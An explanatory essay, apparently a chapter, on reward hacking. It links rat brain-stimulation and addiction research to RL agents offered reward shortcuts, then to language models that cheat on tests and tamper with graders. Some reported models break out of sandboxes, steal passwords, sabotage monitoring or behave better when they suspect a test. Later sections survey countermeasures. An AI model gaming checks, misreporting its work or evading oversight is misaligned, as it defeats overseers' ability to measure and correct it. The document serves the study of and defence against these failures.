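In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats would work for electrical stimulation of the brain. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* recounts that Olds noticed a rat returning repeatedly to the part of an open space where it had received the stimulation. The researchers then built a device that let the rat trigger the current itself, which the rat did energetically and persistently. They never confirmed the electrode's exact location, but X-rays suggested that it was in or near the septal area, deep in the brain. In later work, according to *Dopamine and Beyond*, rats chose stimulation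 over food and water, and a recent burst of current made them work harder for the next one.

These rats are the closest natural parallel to the greenhouse robot with its button, but they tell us little about refusal. The experimenters gave them the first dose without offering a choice, and nothing suggests that the rats had foreseen the consequences and decided against taking it. The rats do show how strongly a direct signal can drive an animal's behaviour once the animal has received it.

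The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has argued for decades that the brain handles wanting a reward separately from liking it, so the rats were not necessarily in bliss. Dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between brain cells, is important for wanting, while liking depends on smaller and more fragile systems that don't need dopamine. According to *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, people given drugs that block dopamine said they wanted food, cocaine or heroin less, but rated the pleasure just as highly.

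Robinson and Berridge (2024) argue in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* that repeated drug use makes some people's dopamine systems more sensitive for a long time. The drug then triggers stronger and stronger urges without giving any more pleasure. Even a hedonist could agree that giving in to such an urge is a mistake.

Berridge and Robinson also distinguish this urge from wanting in the everyday sense, where a person has a goal in mind. *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* explains that cues such as the sight of a needle set off the urge, and that its strength depends partly on the current state of the dopamine system. A former user may therefore sincerely want never to take heroin again, predict accurately what it would do to her, and still feel an overwhelming urge when she meets her old dealer. Thinking harder about the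 consequences may not help much, because the urge didn't come from a belief about them.

*An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, by the economists Shefrin and Thaler (1978), models a person as an organisation containing a farsighted planner and a "doer" who cares only about the present. Even a planner with excellent foresight can fail, because the doer is the one who acts. The planner therefore has to influence the doer's incentives or limit the doer's options.

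This also makes it less reassuring to think that an untouched value function will judge a drug badly. That judgment helps if the same value function makes the choice when the drug is available. The rats that kept pressing a lever for pellets that made them ill suggest that it doesn't always make the choice, even in animals that haven't taken a drug.

### Heroin after Vietnam

People can recover from addiction without extraordinary help, which would almost never happen if cravings were simply irresistible. The sociologist Lee Robins studied American soldiers returning from Vietnam in the early 1970s. *Beyond America's War on Drugs* reports that 45% of the veterans in her survey had used opium or heroin there. Officials feared a wave of addiction at home. But only 5% of those who had been addicted in Vietnam were still addicted in their first year back, according to *Bridging the Gap between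 Philosophers of Mind and Brain Researchers*.

Addiction hadn't permanently destroyed these men's ability to stop. Whether they had become good at resisting heroin is less clear, because coming home took them away from the war, the easy supply and the friends they had used it with. On Robinson and Berridge's theory, they also met fewer of the cues that set off the urge. Someone who thinks addiction is a kind of choice can explain the result just as well, since heroin now cost more and the men had more to lose. On either account, the change in their surroundings probably explains much of why they stopped.

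Other evidence suggests that addicted people do respond to incentives. In a study by Stephen Higgins, cocaine users who received education about the drug and cash rewards for staying off it abstained for significantly longer than those in a twelve-step programme. Gene Heyman's *Addiction and Choice* draws on a survey of more than 42,000 Americans, in which a roughly constant proportion of the people still addicted to a drug quit each year. If 10% quit each year, about 65% would have quit after ten years. We would expect the rate to fall if each further year of use made quitting harder, although a survey like this can't include people who died of their addiction.

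So an urge that sometimes overrides a good plan can still be overcome by a modest change in circumstances. An agent that can foresee its lapses can make such a change in advance. Suppose the greenhouse robot's planner always judges the button correctly, but a faster system acts first and presses it on 1% of passes. If the robot passes the button once a day, it has about a 63% chance of pressing it at least once within 100 days. If the planner chooses a route that passes the button only once every ten days, the chance falls to about 10%. To do as well on the old route, the robot would have to cut its lapses from one in 100 passes to one in 1,000.

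## What learning systems do when offered a shortcut to reward

Researchers can offer a computer program the greenhouse robot's button, though they can't offer people anything quite like it. They can train the program many times, with and without the button, and compare the results. They can also watch what large language models do when a flawed test lets them pass without doing the work.

### A button that relieves every need

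In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained agents on two small grid-world tasks, DoorKey and KeyCorridor. In both, the agent has to pick up a key and unlock a door. It then has to reach a goal square in DoorKey, within 640 steps in total, or pick up a ball in KeyCorridor, within 270. Finishing quickly earns a reward of nearly 1.

An untrained agent rarely finishes the task by luck, so Metoyer added a second reward to guide it. The agent has three "needs", for seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors. Each need starts at 0.5 and grows a little at every step. The agent gains reward when its needs fall and loses reward when they rise.

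Some agents also had a button that set all three needs to zero. Pressing it is what Everitt and colleagues call tampering with the input to the reward function, because it changes the numbers that go into the function but not the function itself.

Metoyer used PPO, a popular learning method that adjusts the policy directly and doesn't plan. Agents learned DoorKey in 71 of 80 runs without the button and in 2 of 80 with it. In KeyCorridor, they succeeded in all 20 runs without the button and in none of 20 with it.

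In one DoorKey setting, agents with only the task reward succeeded in 11 of 20 runs, and agents that also had needs succeeded in all 20. When Metoyer added a button that let the agents relieve those needs themselves, they succeeded in only 1 of 20.

### The task paid more than the button

The agents' failure is surprising because they would have received more reward by finishing the task. Metoyer combines the needs into a single number, the drive *D*, by squaring each one and adding the squares. At the start, *D* is 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. The reward at each step is the amount by which *D* falls, so over *T* steps the total is

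(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_(T−1) − D_T) = D₀ − D_T.

In this telescoping sum, every value between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last remain. *D* can't be negative, so an agent can collect at most 0.75 from its needs in one attempt, however often it presses the button.

For example, suppose the agent presses at the start and gets a reward of 0.75. If each need then grows by 1/160 a step, after 16 steps each is 0.1 and *D* is 0.03. The agent has lost 0.03 in reward over those steps, and a second press only restores it. Discounting makes repeated pressing slightly worse, because each gain comes after the loss it offsets.

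An agent that never finishes the task therefore gets at most 0.75. Metoyer worked out the shortest solution for 200 layouts of each task. A typical DoorKey solution takes 17 steps and earns about 0.98 for the task alone, before discounting. On every layout, an agent that pressed once or twice and also finished could get at least 1.46 after discounting.

The best policy presses the button because the button gives relief immediately, whereas the key and the door are several steps away. If the needs grow quickly, the policy presses it again just before the goal to relieve the needs that built up during the walk. The advantage is tiny, though. In a simplified grid, the button added 0.012 to the value of the best route when needs grew slowly, and 0.048 when they grew faster.

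A real reward maximiser would therefore have pressed the button and solved the task. The trained agents got about 0.7, less than half the available reward. This supports Turner's claim that training an agent with reward doesn't automatically make it maximise reward. But it also shows that a shortcut can still ruin an agent that isn't a reward maximiser.

These agents' choices stayed close to random, so it would be misleading to say that they became addicted. An agent acting at random would press the button on about 14% of steps, and the trained agents pressed it on 6% to 27% of steps, depending on the setting. In DoorKey, they usually picked up the key but rarely opened the door.

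Metoyer suspects that random pressing already provides nearly all the relief an agent can get, and that these frequent rewards drown out the rare reward for finishing. Nobody has tested this explanation. The agents also couldn't foresee what a press would do, so the experiment didn't test whether an agent that judges plans by its present goals would refuse.

### Charging for the button

Metoyer also tried charging the agent for each press, in the DoorKey setting where only 1 of 20 runs had succeeded:

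| Price of a press | Runs that learned the task | Typical share of steps spent pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0% |

In the simplified grid, the best policy stops pressing the button once the penalty for pressing reaches about 0.011, because the button saves little compared with actually relieving the needs. At a penalty of 0.1, some agents still pressed it occasionally. All the agents learned the task, but more slowly than agents without a button.

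This result surprised Metoyer, who had predicted that only 3 of 20 runs would succeed at that setting. Metoyer wrote down predictions before each round of the experiment, and the results did not support 9 of the 23 hypotheses.

When needs grew quickly, agents in up to 18 of 20 DoorKey runs repeatedly dropped a key and picked it up again to relieve the same need. Metoyer also wrongly predicted that this would happen in 12 of 20 KeyCorridor runs at the fastest growth rate, but no agent there kept doing it.

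A third finding changes how we should understand the main result. Metoyer expected that at least a fifth of the agents that reached the goal and later failed would have partly learned the task first. Only 7 of 77 had. Most of the 77 had reached the goal by chance and never learned to do it again, so the button mainly kept them from learning the task rather than drawing them away from a skill they already had.

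The experiment covers two simple tasks and one learning method, PPO, with mostly the same settings. Metoyer didn't vary how strongly PPO encourages random behaviour, which could matter a lot for agents that stayed nearly random.

### Language models that grade themselves

Metoyer's button gives very little reward the second time. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, David Africa and Hans Ting consider a shortcut that gives the full reward every time. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the shortcut is always available and always gives 1, and that honest work gives an average reward of at most *r*, which is less than 1. They prove that taking the shortcut is then always better, for any discount factor γ below 1.

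The proof compares taking the shortcut now with doing one more step of work first. Taking the shortcut forever is worth 1/(1 − γ) = 1 + γ/(1 − γ). One step of work followed by the best possible future is worth at most *r* + γ/(1 − γ), so the shortcut is better by at least 1 − *r*. If the greenhouse robot tends the plants for a day before pressing its original button, it gets 0.6 + 9 = 9.6 units of reward instead of 10, so it loses 0.4 by waiting.

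The proof is about the best policy for getting reward, and Metoyer's agents show that a learner may not find the best policy. Africa and Ting therefore trained two fairly small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks. The models had to judge whether a film review was positive, do single-digit arithmetic, or summarise a news article in one sentence. There were three training conditions:

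- In Control, the reward was an outside score of the answer.
- In Honest, the model also graded its own answer, but its grade didn't affect the reward.
- In Selfgrade, the model's own grade was the reward.

When Llama graded its own summaries for reward, its reward rose to about 0.95, but its outside score, which measured how closely a summary matched the wording of a reference summary, was about 0.05. In the control condition, both were about 0.20. Even a good summary could get a low outside score if its wording differed from the reference.

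Some of the inflation was overconfidence. On summaries, self-grades were higher than outside scores by about 0.92 in Selfgrade and about 0.55 in Honest, so control of the reward accounts for roughly 0.37 of the gap. On film reviews, the gap was about 0.20 in Selfgrade and close to zero or negative in Honest.

Llama mostly stopped doing the tasks in Selfgrade, while Mistral still got about 75% of its arithmetic right as it inflated its grades. Giving itself a high grade didn't prevent Mistral from answering correctly, so it had no conflicting reward to refuse. In that respect, the self-grade is like a button that the robot can press while it keeps watering the plants.

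The experiment confirms that training reinforces a shortcut the model can easily try. It doesn't show whether the models wanted reward, since they may simply have learned to write a high number after each answer.

### How often large models cheat

Researchers gave Llama and Mistral their shortcut, but larger models often find their own. Developers commonly train a model to write software by rewarding it when its code passes hidden tests. The model can get the same reward by finding the answers or tampering with the tests.

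Measured rates of cheating to get reward range from 0% to 95%. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of the research, warns against pooling these rates because the tests define cheating differently and offer different opportunities for it.

In Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 never exploited the tests, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero did so 13.9% of the time. *EvalSafetyGap* compares R1-Zero with its sibling DeepSeek-V3, which had less reinforcement learning and exploited them 0.6% of the time. This suggests that reinforcement learning encouraged the cheating, but the comparison covers only one pair of models.

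A rate of zero on one test doesn't mean similar models will behave well elsewhere. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6, the direct successor to one of the two models that scored zero, tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of a test called MirrorCode.

Cheating can make it hard to measure what a model can do. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. METR estimates how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate drops to half. Its estimate for this model was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

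The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes similar problems in its hacking exercises. Every model the institute checked sometimes broke the rules, and more capable models didn't break them consistently more or less often. When researchers asked afterwards, the models described what they had done as wrong less than half of the time.

In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face and several other victims. Rogero says they were apparently trying to cheat on tests OpenAI had given them.

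*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested whether models would look for a shortcut even after it had been removed. Gui chose 20 difficult problems from large software projects such as Linux, deleted the later versions of the code that contained the real solutions, and blocked internet access. Nearly every model still looked for the answer, usually after an honest attempt had stalled. Some searched the hidden storage that holds old versions of the code, and then the rest of the disk.

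Gui thinks the models learned to do this in training environments where they could actually find the answers. That is plausible, because the models used very similar commands. But a model deliberately pursuing reward would also search, since it couldn't be sure there was nothing to find.

The newest models from some developers seem to cheat much less. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes tests by the AI safety firm Gray Swan in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took a shortcut 0.8% of the time, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so 62.8% of the time. Such a large difference between models of the same period suggests that training greatly affects how often a model cheats.

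### Whether it helps to tell them not to

If a model cheats because it has misunderstood what people want, a clear instruction should stop it. METR tested this in 2025, and Rogero reproduces the results. Without any instruction, the model cheated in 80% of attempts. Adding "Please do not cheat" made no difference, and "Please do not reward hack" reduced the rate to 70%. When METR told the model to use only methods the task's designer probably intended, the rate rose to 95%.

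Instructions worked better on a later model. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives results for tasks that can't be done honestly, so that the only way to pass is to cheat:

| Model | Type of impossible task | Cheating without an instruction | Cheating when told not to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Using a computer | 24.0% | 31.6% |
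| Claude Mythos Preview | Coding | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Using a computer | 13.3% | 3.8% |

Mythos Preview still cheated on a fifth of the coding tasks when explicitly told not to, so misunderstanding can't be the whole explanation. The two other possibilities are that the model has a habit of cheating that the instruction doesn't override, or that it is pursuing a high score and expects cheating to bring one.

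### Habit or pursuit of reward

Adams and Dickinson's experiment with rats and sugar pellets suggests a way to separate these explanations. Researchers can change what a learner expects from a reward without letting it practise, then see whether its behaviour changes.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, trained two copies of a language model on thousands of invented documents about its grader, the program that scores its work. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The documents never showed a model acting on them.

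The researchers then gave each copy a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish only by using it. A model with a fixed habit should behave the same way whichever documents it has read. A model that wants to please its developers should follow the leaders, and one that seeks reward should follow the grader.

They tried this on versions of OpenAI's o3 that were saved at different points in its reinforcement learning and had no safety training. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The effect of beliefs about the grader grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

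A similar change appeared in trivial choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. On average, later versions sided more with the grader, while their choices between other authorities, such as users and company leaders, changed much less. Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. It raised the average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 points to 86 in the open model gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 points to 15 in Kimi K2.5, another open model.

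These results are the best evidence so far for Christiano's objection to Turner, that training tends to favour agents that do whatever they expect will bring reward. They count against the idea that trained models only repeat what has worked. But they are compatible with Turner's weaker claim that training doesn't *necessarily* produce a reward-seeker, particularly since the early version of o3 was much less sensitive to the grader.

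One limit of the test is that later versions might simply have absorbed the documents better, although the researchers examined this and other explanations and found none that accounted for the change. The test also can't be used to distinguish a reward-seeker from other fitness-seekers or from a schemer, because it doesn't show whether a model wants the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

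Other evidence suggests that many models don't have a single, general drive for reward. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) planted shortcuts in 21 text games and found that a model's cheating in one setting didn't predict its cheating in another. Some of this variation arises because some bugs are harder to find, but separate habits, each tied to particular settings, would produce the same pattern.

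The documents a model is trained on may also affect how much it cheats. In preliminary work, Hu, Wright and colleagues found that documents discussing Claude's tendency to cheat could make a model cheat more or less, even though they contained no examples of cheating (*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*). That training didn't reward cheating, so reward can't be the only source of the behaviour.

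### What models learn from cheating

A model that gets away with small tricks may go on to worse ones. Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in 2024 by training language models in a series of environments where the models could cheat. Some models then rewrote their own reward function, which nobody had trained them to do. Further training against the easily detected tricks didn't completely stop this tampering. A critic objected that the set-up looked so much like a trick question that a model might reasonably have thought it was supposed to tamper.

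In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a broader effect in environments like those the company uses to train its products. According to Rogero, models that learned to cheat also became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Ordinary training with human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversations, but not from more complex tasks.

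This is hard to explain if a model learns only the particular acts that earn reward, because sabotaging safety research wasn't one of them. We also wouldn't expect it from a pure reward maximiser, unless the sabotage brought it more reward. The models seem to have learned something more general about how to behave.

What the models learned also depended on how the researchers presented the task. When they told a model during training that cheating was acceptable, learning to cheat affected its behaviour elsewhere much less. Cheating earned reward either way, but it went against the developers' wishes only when they hadn't allowed it. This fits Turner's view that reward strengthens whatever thinking led to an action, and that the same action can come from different thoughts.

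A later Anthropic experiment produced something closer to a reward-seeker. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model in 80 real training environments that they knew had exploitable flaws. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its restricted environment, stole passwords and attacked other companies' computers to get an answer key. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function. Before this training, the model never made unauthorised attacks.

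But the model behaved well in tests where there was no obvious grader and misbehaviour wouldn't earn a high score. The researchers found no sign that it was trying to preserve itself, sabotage research or gain reward beyond the current episode. It would probably press the greenhouse button if a grader were scoring it, but there is little reason to expect it to guard the button for years afterwards, as Cohen's far-sighted agent would.

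### Models that know they are being tested

A low rate of cheating could mean that a model doesn't want the shortcut, or that it suspects a test. In November 2026, the LessWrong user peralice reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in only about 10% of runs on a set of tasks where cheating was tempting, compared with about 30% for the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5.

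For one task on which Fable 5.2 cheated, peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The model's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. With the same line, the previous version, Fable 5.1, only went from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also exploited an unintended flaw in an ordinary coding test. These results are tentative and come from a couple of days' work.

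In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic examined the internals of two recent models during behavioural tests. It found that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5. Anthropic gave little indication of whether this awareness made the models behave better or worse.

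METR had said in June that it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, in case the model had learned to avoid detection. Fable 5.2's response to the added line fits that worry, since a model that cared about doing the task properly shouldn't need to know that someone is measuring its behaviour. But the model may also have taken the line as a kind of instruction that its conduct mattered in this task, not just its score.

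## How refusal can be built into a learning agent

Metoyer got agents to leave the button alone by penalizing them for each press, but this worked only because Metoyer knew the button was there. Designers don't foresee most of the shortcuts an agent will find. It would help if the agent could judge a shortcut by its own standards and decline to learn from it.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) turns present-goal evaluation into a training method that builds refusal into a learning agent. The theorem about realistic agents concerns an agent that can choose its next utility function. An ordinary learner can't do that, but rewards still change what it values. For example, two presses of the day-long button were enough to make the greenhouse robot prefer it. The method therefore treats a new experience as a proposed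 change to the agent.

### Forecasting what an experience would do

The agent has a value function, a memory of past experiences that it trains on repeatedly, and a reward model, which predicts the reward for each action. When something new happens, it goes through these steps:

1. It compares the reward with the reward model's prediction. If they are close, it stores the experience and carries on.
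2. If the reward is surprising, it makes two copies of itself. One copy trains on the memory alone, and the other trains for just as long on the memory plus the new experience.
3. It simulates what each copy would then do. It scores both futures with its present reward model and value function, which stay frozen during the comparison.
4. It keeps the experience if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well as the other. Otherwise it discards the experience and starts the task again.

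The score of a simulated future is

G = R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + … + γ^(n−1) × R(s_(n−1), a_(n−1)) + γ^n × Q(s_n, a_n).

Here s and a are the situation and action at each step, R is the reward model's prediction, and γ is the discount factor. After n simulated steps, the value function Q estimates the reward that would follow. The agent averages G over several simulated runs. In the grid worlds, the defaults are 5,000 training updates for each copy and 30 steps for each simulated run.

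Suppose the greenhouse robot presses the day-long button by accident and receives a reward of 1. Until now it has valued a day with the button at 0 and a day of tending at 0.6. The copy that ignores the press goes on tending. With n = 3, its score is 0.6 + 0.54 + 0.486 + 0.729 × 6 = 6. The copy that trains on the press learns to press every day, and the frozen values give that future a score of 0. The robot therefore discards the experience and still values a day with the button at 0.

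But the agent has still pressed the button once. Because the method controls only what an agent learns after trying a shortcut, it can't prevent the first try. The method wouldn't help with the original button, because the first press ends the tending.

### The guarantee and its proof

Opryshko and colleagues also proved how large a mistake the method can make. Let J₊ be the true value, by the designer's standards, of what the agent would do after learning from the experience. Let J₀ be the true value of what it would do otherwise, and let Ĵ₊ and Ĵ₀ be the agent's own scores for the two. Suppose each score is within ε of the true value. If learning from the experience would lower the true value by more than 2ε, then

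Ĵ₊ ≤ J₊ + ε < (J₀ − 2ε) + ε = J₀ − ε ≤ Ĵ₀,

so the score falls and the agent discards the experience. The same argument in reverse shows that it never discards an experience that would raise the true value by more than 2ε.

The greenhouse robot would lose 6 units by learning to press the day-long button. It is certain to discard the press if ε is 1, but the guarantee no longer applies if ε is 3 or more.

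When the simulation is accurate, ε is at most

(1 − γ^n)/(1 − γ) × ε_R + γ^n × ε_Q,

where ε_R is the reward model's largest error about a single step and ε_Q is the value function's largest error. If these are 0.05 and 2 for the robot, ε is at most 1.85 when it simulates one step, and about 0.56 when it simulates 30. Simulating further ahead helps because the robot then relies less on its value function.

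The proof is short because it assumes the hard part, which is that the agent correctly estimates the value of a shortcut it has barely tried. A reward model that has never seen a button press might not give one a low score. The guarantee also covers only one experience at a time, so many small losses could add up. However, the agent scores both copies with the same frozen values and from the same starting points, so many of its errors should cancel out.

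### The box and the extra 5

In the main illustration, an agent moves up and down a small grid, and stepping on an arrow moves a box in the arrow's direction. The designer wants the box to go up. When the box reaches the top, it jumps back to the centre, so the task never ends.

The agent first learns in a safe version of this world. In the full version, a square at the bottom gives an extra reward of 5. An agent that maximises reward keeps returning to this square through the down arrows, which push the box the wrong way.

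An ordinary learner does this. With the new method, the copy of the agent that trains on the reward of 5 also learns to do it. But the agent scores the copies using frozen values from a world where only moving the box up was worthwhile. That copy therefore scores lower than the one that keeps pushing the box up, and the agent discards the reward of 5.

The agent accepts some surprising rewards. When Opryshko and colleagues put the 5 at the top, where collecting it didn't interfere with the box, the agent kept all its experiences and learned the best policy. They also tested an agent that discarded every surprising reward without making a forecast. It lost useful information and never reached the best policy.

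### Results on seven tasks

Opryshko and colleagues tested the method on four grid worlds and three simulated robots, with 10 runs of each:

| Task | What the designer wants | The shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | Move a box up | A square at the bottom pays an extra 5 |
| Absent Supervisor | Reach a goal without crossing a forbidden square | Crossing costs nothing when the supervisor is away |
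| Tomato Watering | Keep tomatoes watered | A bucket makes every square look like a watered tomato |
| Rocks and Diamonds | Bring diamonds, not rocks, to a goal area | A switch makes rocks pay 10 |
| Reacher | Move the tip of a robot arm to a target | Holding the tip in a hidden spot for 15 steps pays 50 |
| Ant | Walk forward | Hitting the ground hard at speed pays a bonus |
| HalfCheetah | Run forward | Running fast with the front end low pays a bonus |

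The ordinary learners took the shortcuts, but agents using the new method did about as well at the real task as agents trained on the designer's true score, which the new method never uses. They also kept improving after their early training, and on the robot tasks they did much better than agents that stopped learning at that point.

However, a simpler design did nearly as well. Opryshko and colleagues froze only the reward model after early training, trained the agent on that model's predictions instead of the real rewards, and did no forecasting. The resulting agents matched those trained on the true score in five of the seven tasks. Much of the protection may therefore come from learning a decent reward model before the agent encounters the shortcut.

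Forecasting made a clear difference in Absent Supervisor, where nine of the ten runs with a frozen reward model did worse than the worst run trained on the true score. In one Ant run, the agent exploited errors in its frozen reward model, so its predicted reward rose sharply while its walking got much worse.

### What the method depends on

The agent has to forecast a long stretch of training. Opryshko and colleagues tried a check that compared the agent just before and after a single update, but it didn't reliably prevent hacking. For example, the greenhouse robot's first press of the day-long button doesn't change what the robot does, so the check detects no problem. After the second press it prefers the button, but by then the button also scores higher under the values the robot uses for the check.

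The agent also needs some experience that doesn't include the shortcut. With no early training in the safe version of Box Moving, it behaved like an ordinary learner. After 100 training steps some runs avoided the shortcut, and after 300 all of them did. Most still hadn't learned the best policy even for the safe version, so a rough idea of the goal was enough. The designers had to build a version of the grid worlds without the shortcut, but the robots could get this experience from random movements, which were unlikely to trigger the bonus.

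Penalising rejected experiences worked less well than discarding them. When the agent stored them with a large negative reward, they built up in its memory, and the copies learned from that memory to avoid the shortcut. The forecast then no longer showed what the shortcut would lead to, so the agent became worse at recognising it.

The tomato task needed a simulation that kept track of the real tomatoes even when the agent wore the bucket. If the simulation had also shown watered tomatoes everywhere, wearing the bucket would have scored well. Opryshko and colleagues supplied a simulation that tracked the real tomatoes, and compare this to someone in virtual reality who still knows where their body is. Tracking the real tomatoes is much of what makes the problem hard, so supplying this simulation made the task much easier. The agents in all the main experiments used the true rules of their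 worlds for these simulations. Opryshko and colleagues tried a learned simulation only in Box Moving, where it worked.

Even harmless changes could make the agents less reliable. Increasing the number of supervisors in the Absent Supervisor environment from one to ten changed only what the agent saw, but it made the agent detect the shortcut less consistently.

Forecasting also lengthened training on the robot tasks, from 75 to 135 minutes for the arm (1.8 times as long) and from 65 to 272 minutes for HalfCheetah (4.2 times as long).

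The method can't catch a flaw already in the agent's values. If the boat in the racing game has learned that stray points are good, it will give a high score to a future spent circling to collect them. If the greenhouse camera has always overrated wet leaves, the robot won't refuse to mist them.

The method could also block corrections. Suppose the owner starts rewarding the robot for pulling up weeds that it has learned to value. Learning from these rewards would lower its score from 6 to 2, so the robot would discard the rewards. The method only filters the robot's memory, so the robot wouldn't try to keep the owner away, but the owner would have to correct it some other way.

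### Staying close to a trusted policy

Another approach is to limit how far the agent can depart from a policy that people already trust. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) start from the idea that designers choose a reward because it correlates with what they want in the situations they have in mind. The camera's score is a good guide to how the plants are doing while the robot behaves like an ordinary gardener, but not when the robot holds photographs up to the lens.

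Their agent maximises

average reward − σ√(1 − r²) × √χ².

Here σ is the standard deviation of the reward and r is its correlation with what the designer really wants, both measured under the trusted policy. χ² is the agent's share of time in each situation divided by the trusted policy's share, minus 1, averaged over the agent's time.

Suppose the trusted policy blocks the lens with something 1% of the time, and the robot considers holding a photograph in front of it half the time. Then χ² is 0.5 × (50 − 1) + 0.5 × (0.5/0.99 − 1), or about 24. If r is 0.8 and σ is 0.1, the penalty is about 0.30 a day. The photograph would raise the robot's average reward by about 0.20, so it isn't worth using. If the trusted policy never blocked the lens, the penalty would be infinite.

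Laidlaw and colleagues tested this in five settings. In a tomato-watering grid world, the trusted policy had a true score of 5.9. An agent that maximised the flawed reward without a penalty scored 2.4, and one with the penalty scored 9.2. In a simulation of insulin treatment, penalising unusual doses wasn't enough, because slightly low doses can together cause dangerous blood sugar levels. Penalising unusual blood sugar levels worked much better.

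These results use the penalty strength that gave the best true score, which a designer normally couldn't measure. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) avoid relying on the true score by training the agent against the worst reward function that still has the assumed correlation with the given one. Their agents did better in the worst case. They also found that agents trained by the original method sometimes entered situations the trusted policy never reached, because the network that estimates the penalty hadn't trained long enough.

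Opryshko and colleagues raise a more basic difficulty: the best policy may also be far from the trusted one. They checked whether any penalty strength would rank the best policy above both the trusted policy and the shortcut. In Rocks and Diamonds, none did in any of the ten runs. In Box Moving, the result depended mainly on how they turned each agent's learned values into a policy. With one method, no suitable strength existed in any run, while with the other, a suitable strength existed in four or six of the ten runs, depending on how they measured distance. They didn't train agents with the penalty, and the approach may work better with a different trusted policy.

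The trusted policy may be uncertain. Developers of language models often keep a model close to an earlier version that learned to imitate people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a good imitator in an unfamiliar situation can't rule out simple behaviour that the people it imitates would never choose. Suppose the imitator thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that, after the first snowfall, a gardener would press the button every day forever. The usual penalty grows with the logarithm of the odds, so a robot that does this receives a total penalty of about 10 bits, however long it continues.

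They proved a general version of this for an ideal imitator and found signs of the problem when they trained a real language model. They propose an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure, but nobody can yet run the ideal version.

### Keeping the judge out of the agent's reach

Designers can also try to remove the incentive to tamper with rewards, so that the agent has nothing to refuse. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) does this by having the agent draw two actions independently from its policy at each step. The agent carries out one, asks a supervisor about the other, and learns only from the answer. The supervisor has to consider each action's long-term effects, because the agent only tries to maximize approval for that action.

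Suppose the owner gives watering an approval of 0.6 and taping over the lens 0, but taping adds 5 to whatever score comes back. If the owner judges the action the robot takes, taping scores 5 and beats watering. Now suppose the robot asks about an action chosen separately from the one it takes, and it tapes the lens 10% of the time. Taping then adds an average of 0.5 to the score of either action it asks about, so watering wins with 1.1 against 0.5.

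The proof works the same way. Let k be the action the agent asks about, let d(k) be its approval, and let c be the amount that tampering adds. Let g(k) be the change to the policy that makes k more likely. The average update is

E[(d(k) + c) × g(k)] = E[d(k) × g(k)] + E[c] × E[g(k)].

Because the agent draws its actions independently, the expectation of the last term is the product of the expectations of its two factors. One of these, E[g(k)], is zero, because making one action more likely makes the others less likely and the changes cancel on average. So only the honest approval affects the average update.

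Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where agents collect apples. The distance between two blocks records the feedback, and the agent can change it by moving the blocks. The results are averages of two training runs:

| How the agent learned | Episodes with tampering | Average task score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reward with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
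| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Approval of a separate action, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of a separate action, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward the agent couldn't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

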